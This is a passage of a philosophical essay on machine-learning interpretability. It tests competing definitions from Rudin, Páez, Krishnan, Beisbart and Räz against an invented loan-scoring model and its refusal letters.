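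The invented loan formula is already the kind of model Rudin wants. The lender can see from the formula why the applicant scored 30, without LIME, SHAP or any other explanation method. The lender still has to choose which facts to put in the letter, decide how to word them, and find out whether people understand the result. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a simple formula were worse at correcting its mistakes. Rudin's approach therefore removes the need for explanation methods in some cases, but explanations are still needed and interpretability remains the goal.

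#### Must explanations of black boxes be wrong?

Rudin's claim that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" is true of an imperfect copy presented as an account of every case, but not of every explanation. If the lender reruns a black box with no missed payments and it returns a score of 50, then "With no missed payments you would have scored 50" is true, even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends putting interpretability ahead of completeness as broadly the right approach to networks that nobody can read.

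Rudin also objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change isn't the same for everyone. Paying off 1,000 of debt may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another, and the lender's file may not show which. This is a good reason to offer several counterfactuals, but it doesn't make any of them false.

#### The cost in accuracy

The usual argument for black boxes is that they predict better. Rudin replies that for structured data with meaningful inputs, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Her team gained much more by reading the models, noticing problems in the data and correcting them.

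Räz agrees that people should prefer a readable model to an unreadable one if it predicts about as well, and cites evidence that readable models do so on tabular data. He adds that a less accurate model is also flawed, because it is further from the truth about the world. A lender that chose a simple but inaccurate formula could fully explain every refusal and still refuse many people who would have repaid.

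Rudin's argument applies fully to the lender, because loan applications are tables of meaningful figures. It applies less clearly to photographs and free text. She thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

She also suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even the weaker rule would require a lender to build an interpretable model and compare it with its black box before refusing anyone a loan.

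### Is there one concept?

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a large network that gives the same scores but that nobody can read. The lender sends the refused applicant a true counterfactual, and the applicant understands it. Is the network interpretable?

| Whose definition | Answer |
|---|---|
| Mittelstadt and colleagues | To this applicant and for this decision, yes; as a whole, hardly |
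| Erasmus and colleagues | Yes, if someone can derive the letter from a fuller explanation |
| Broniatowski | Yes, as far as the letter shows what the result means for the applicant's goals |
| Lipton | It has an after-the-fact explanation but isn't transparent |
| Rudin | No, because people can't read the model itself |

All five could agree that the network is unreadable, that the letter is true and that the applicant understood it. So far they disagree only about definitions. Only Rudin also says what the lender should have done, which is keep the formula.

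Because definitions vary this much, Beisbart and Räz doubt that they share a single concept. They compare one definition that requires people to understand a system's operations with another that requires people to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data. An economist could learn something about borrowers from the lender's model, as the second definition requires, without understanding how the model operates. Beisbart and Räz would treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as the same thing and define both in terms of understanding, though they accept that this may not produce a unified picture. Räz takes a similar view in his chapter for a 2026 volume on the philosophy of machine learning, but he hopes researchers can identify a limited set of reasonable questions, each with a limited set of acceptable answers.

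The best reply is that a single concept can give different results for different people. A shoe can fit one person and not another without "fits" having several meanings. Similarly, "this person can understand this thing" is one relation, which may hold for an applicant and a refusal but not for an auditor and a whole model. The reply works less well for the economist, who understands borrowers and not the model. Understanding borrowers is better described as a different goal.

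Whichever side is right, the lender should state who can understand what about its model, rather than publish a single interpretability score that averages over people and questions with little in common. Beisbart and Räz point out that who can understand what can be a matter of objective fact, even though people care about different aspects.

A newer dispute, about whether explanations of models are causal, is also mostly verbal. *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (Buijsman, 2026) interprets these explanations in non-causal terms. Whether we call the dependence causal or mathematical, an analyst who changes the missed payments from 2 to 0 gets a score of 50, and the letter stays the same.

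### Could the lender pursue its real aims directly?

According to Beisbart and Räz, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people want interpretability for the sake of other aims, such as justifying a model's results or detecting discrimination. On their account, she concludes that we should pursue these aims without mentioning interpretability, since we can describe them that way.

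The lender could do much of its work this way, without anybody understanding the model. It can compare refusal rates to find out whether it refuses women more often than men, and it can test its model on past loans to find out how well the model predicts repayment. It could even protect the refused applicant from a wrong payment record by having an employee confirm every missed payment before the lender refuses anyone.

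In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote makes a related argument about medicine. He holds that a model's opacity is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that the model works beyond its training data or to help clinicians make good decisions with it. He then compares three remedies: explanation methods, reliance on a model's track record, and models that are interpretable by design.

Beisbart and Räz think Krishnan reaches this conclusion too quickly. They argue that interpretability might be valuable in itself or, if it isn't, might still be an all-purpose means, like money. The comparison is only partly convincing because, unlike money, understanding that serves one purpose may not serve another. The understanding that lets an applicant dispute a payment record won't help a developer find out why the database contains the code 99.

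A better reply is that people can test only for problems they have thought of. Lipton describes a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to those with asthma. The prediction fitted the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given patients with asthma less care. This pattern would have improved the model's score on an accuracy test that used the same hospital's records, but someone who could read the model would see that it linked asthma to lower risk and would ask why.

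Some aims include understanding itself. A lender that checked every record perfectly would wrongly refuse fewer applicants, but under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* it would still have to give European applicants an explanation they could understand for an automated refusal.

So Krishnan's argument doesn't justify abandoning interpretability, but it is a good reason to name the aim first. Before a lender buys an explanation tool to show that its model is fair, it should ask whether comparing refusal rates would show this better. Erasmus and colleagues concede that the problems of opacity have other solutions, but reply that this doesn't make defining interpretability pointless.

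### Should the goal be understanding instead of explanation?

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives three reasons for aiming at understanding. First, an explanation has to be true, which he thinks is impossible for many black boxes. Second, what helps people understand depends on their background and interests. Third, people's trust depends on their goals and tolerance for risk as well as on what they have learned about the model.

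Páez's *Axe the X in XAI*, written for the same 2026 volume as Räz's chapter, proposes replacing "explainable AI" with "understandable AI". Páez treats understanding as success in using what one knows. A student who has only memorised that carbon dioxide causes global warming doesn't yet understand global warming. Somebody who understands a model can predict the effect of changing an input, repair the model, or even game it.

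Much of this disagreement is also about wording. Mittelstadt and colleagues already treat explanation as a way to produce understanding, and the lender's test on volunteers measures success much as Páez recommends.

Erasmus and colleagues still disagree with Páez about whether understanding requires an explanation. They hold that nobody can understand what they can't explain, while Páez thinks models, examples and analogies can lead to understanding without one. Suppose the lender puts a loan calculator on its website, and the applicant tries thirty combinations of income, debt and missed payments until they can predict every result. On Páez's view they understand the model, although nobody has explained it to them. A lender persuaded by this might also offer the calculator, but it would probably still need the letter, since American and European law both require it to state something about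 its reasons.

A calculator would also make the model easier to game. Lipton notes that American borrowers can already improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits, which doesn't make them any more able to repay. Rudin blames such problems on the design of the score, since a well-designed score would go up only when a borrower became more likely to repay.

#### How false may a simplification be?

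The larger practical difference is that Páez asks only that simplified copies of a model, such as short lists of rules, be "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. He prefers these copies to isolated counterfactuals. He argues that people can learn from a counterfactual how to get a different result, but not why the result changes.

For the loan model, such a copy might be:

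- If your file shows any missed payments, you need an income of at least 60.
- If it shows none, your income must exceed your debt by at least 30.

The applicant who corrected one missed payment, kept the other and applied again did not learn from the counterfactual "If you had missed none, we would have approved it" that they would be refused. They would have learned this from the rules, because their income was still only 40. This supports Páez. But the first rule omits the words "with the same debt", so a reader with two missed payments who reached an income of 60 but had borrowed more in the meantime would expect approval and be refused.

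Páez's reason for settling for "true enough" is weaker than it looks. He argues that nobody can give a verifiably true account of a network's output, because many different settings of its weights would predict equally well and we can't tell which one produced the result. The training data don't determine the weights, but the lender doesn't have to infer them from the data if they are stored on its own computer. An outsider may be unable to check them. The lender has a true account, but it is far too long to read, as Erasmus and colleagues said.

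Beisbart and Räz suggest a compromise in which explanations must be true, but understanding can rest partly on simplifications, provided people know where these go wrong. The lender could follow this by giving accurate reasons for the refusal, as the law requires. It could separately offer the two rules to people planning a new application, with a note that anyone who has missed payments and owes more than 10 may need a higher income.
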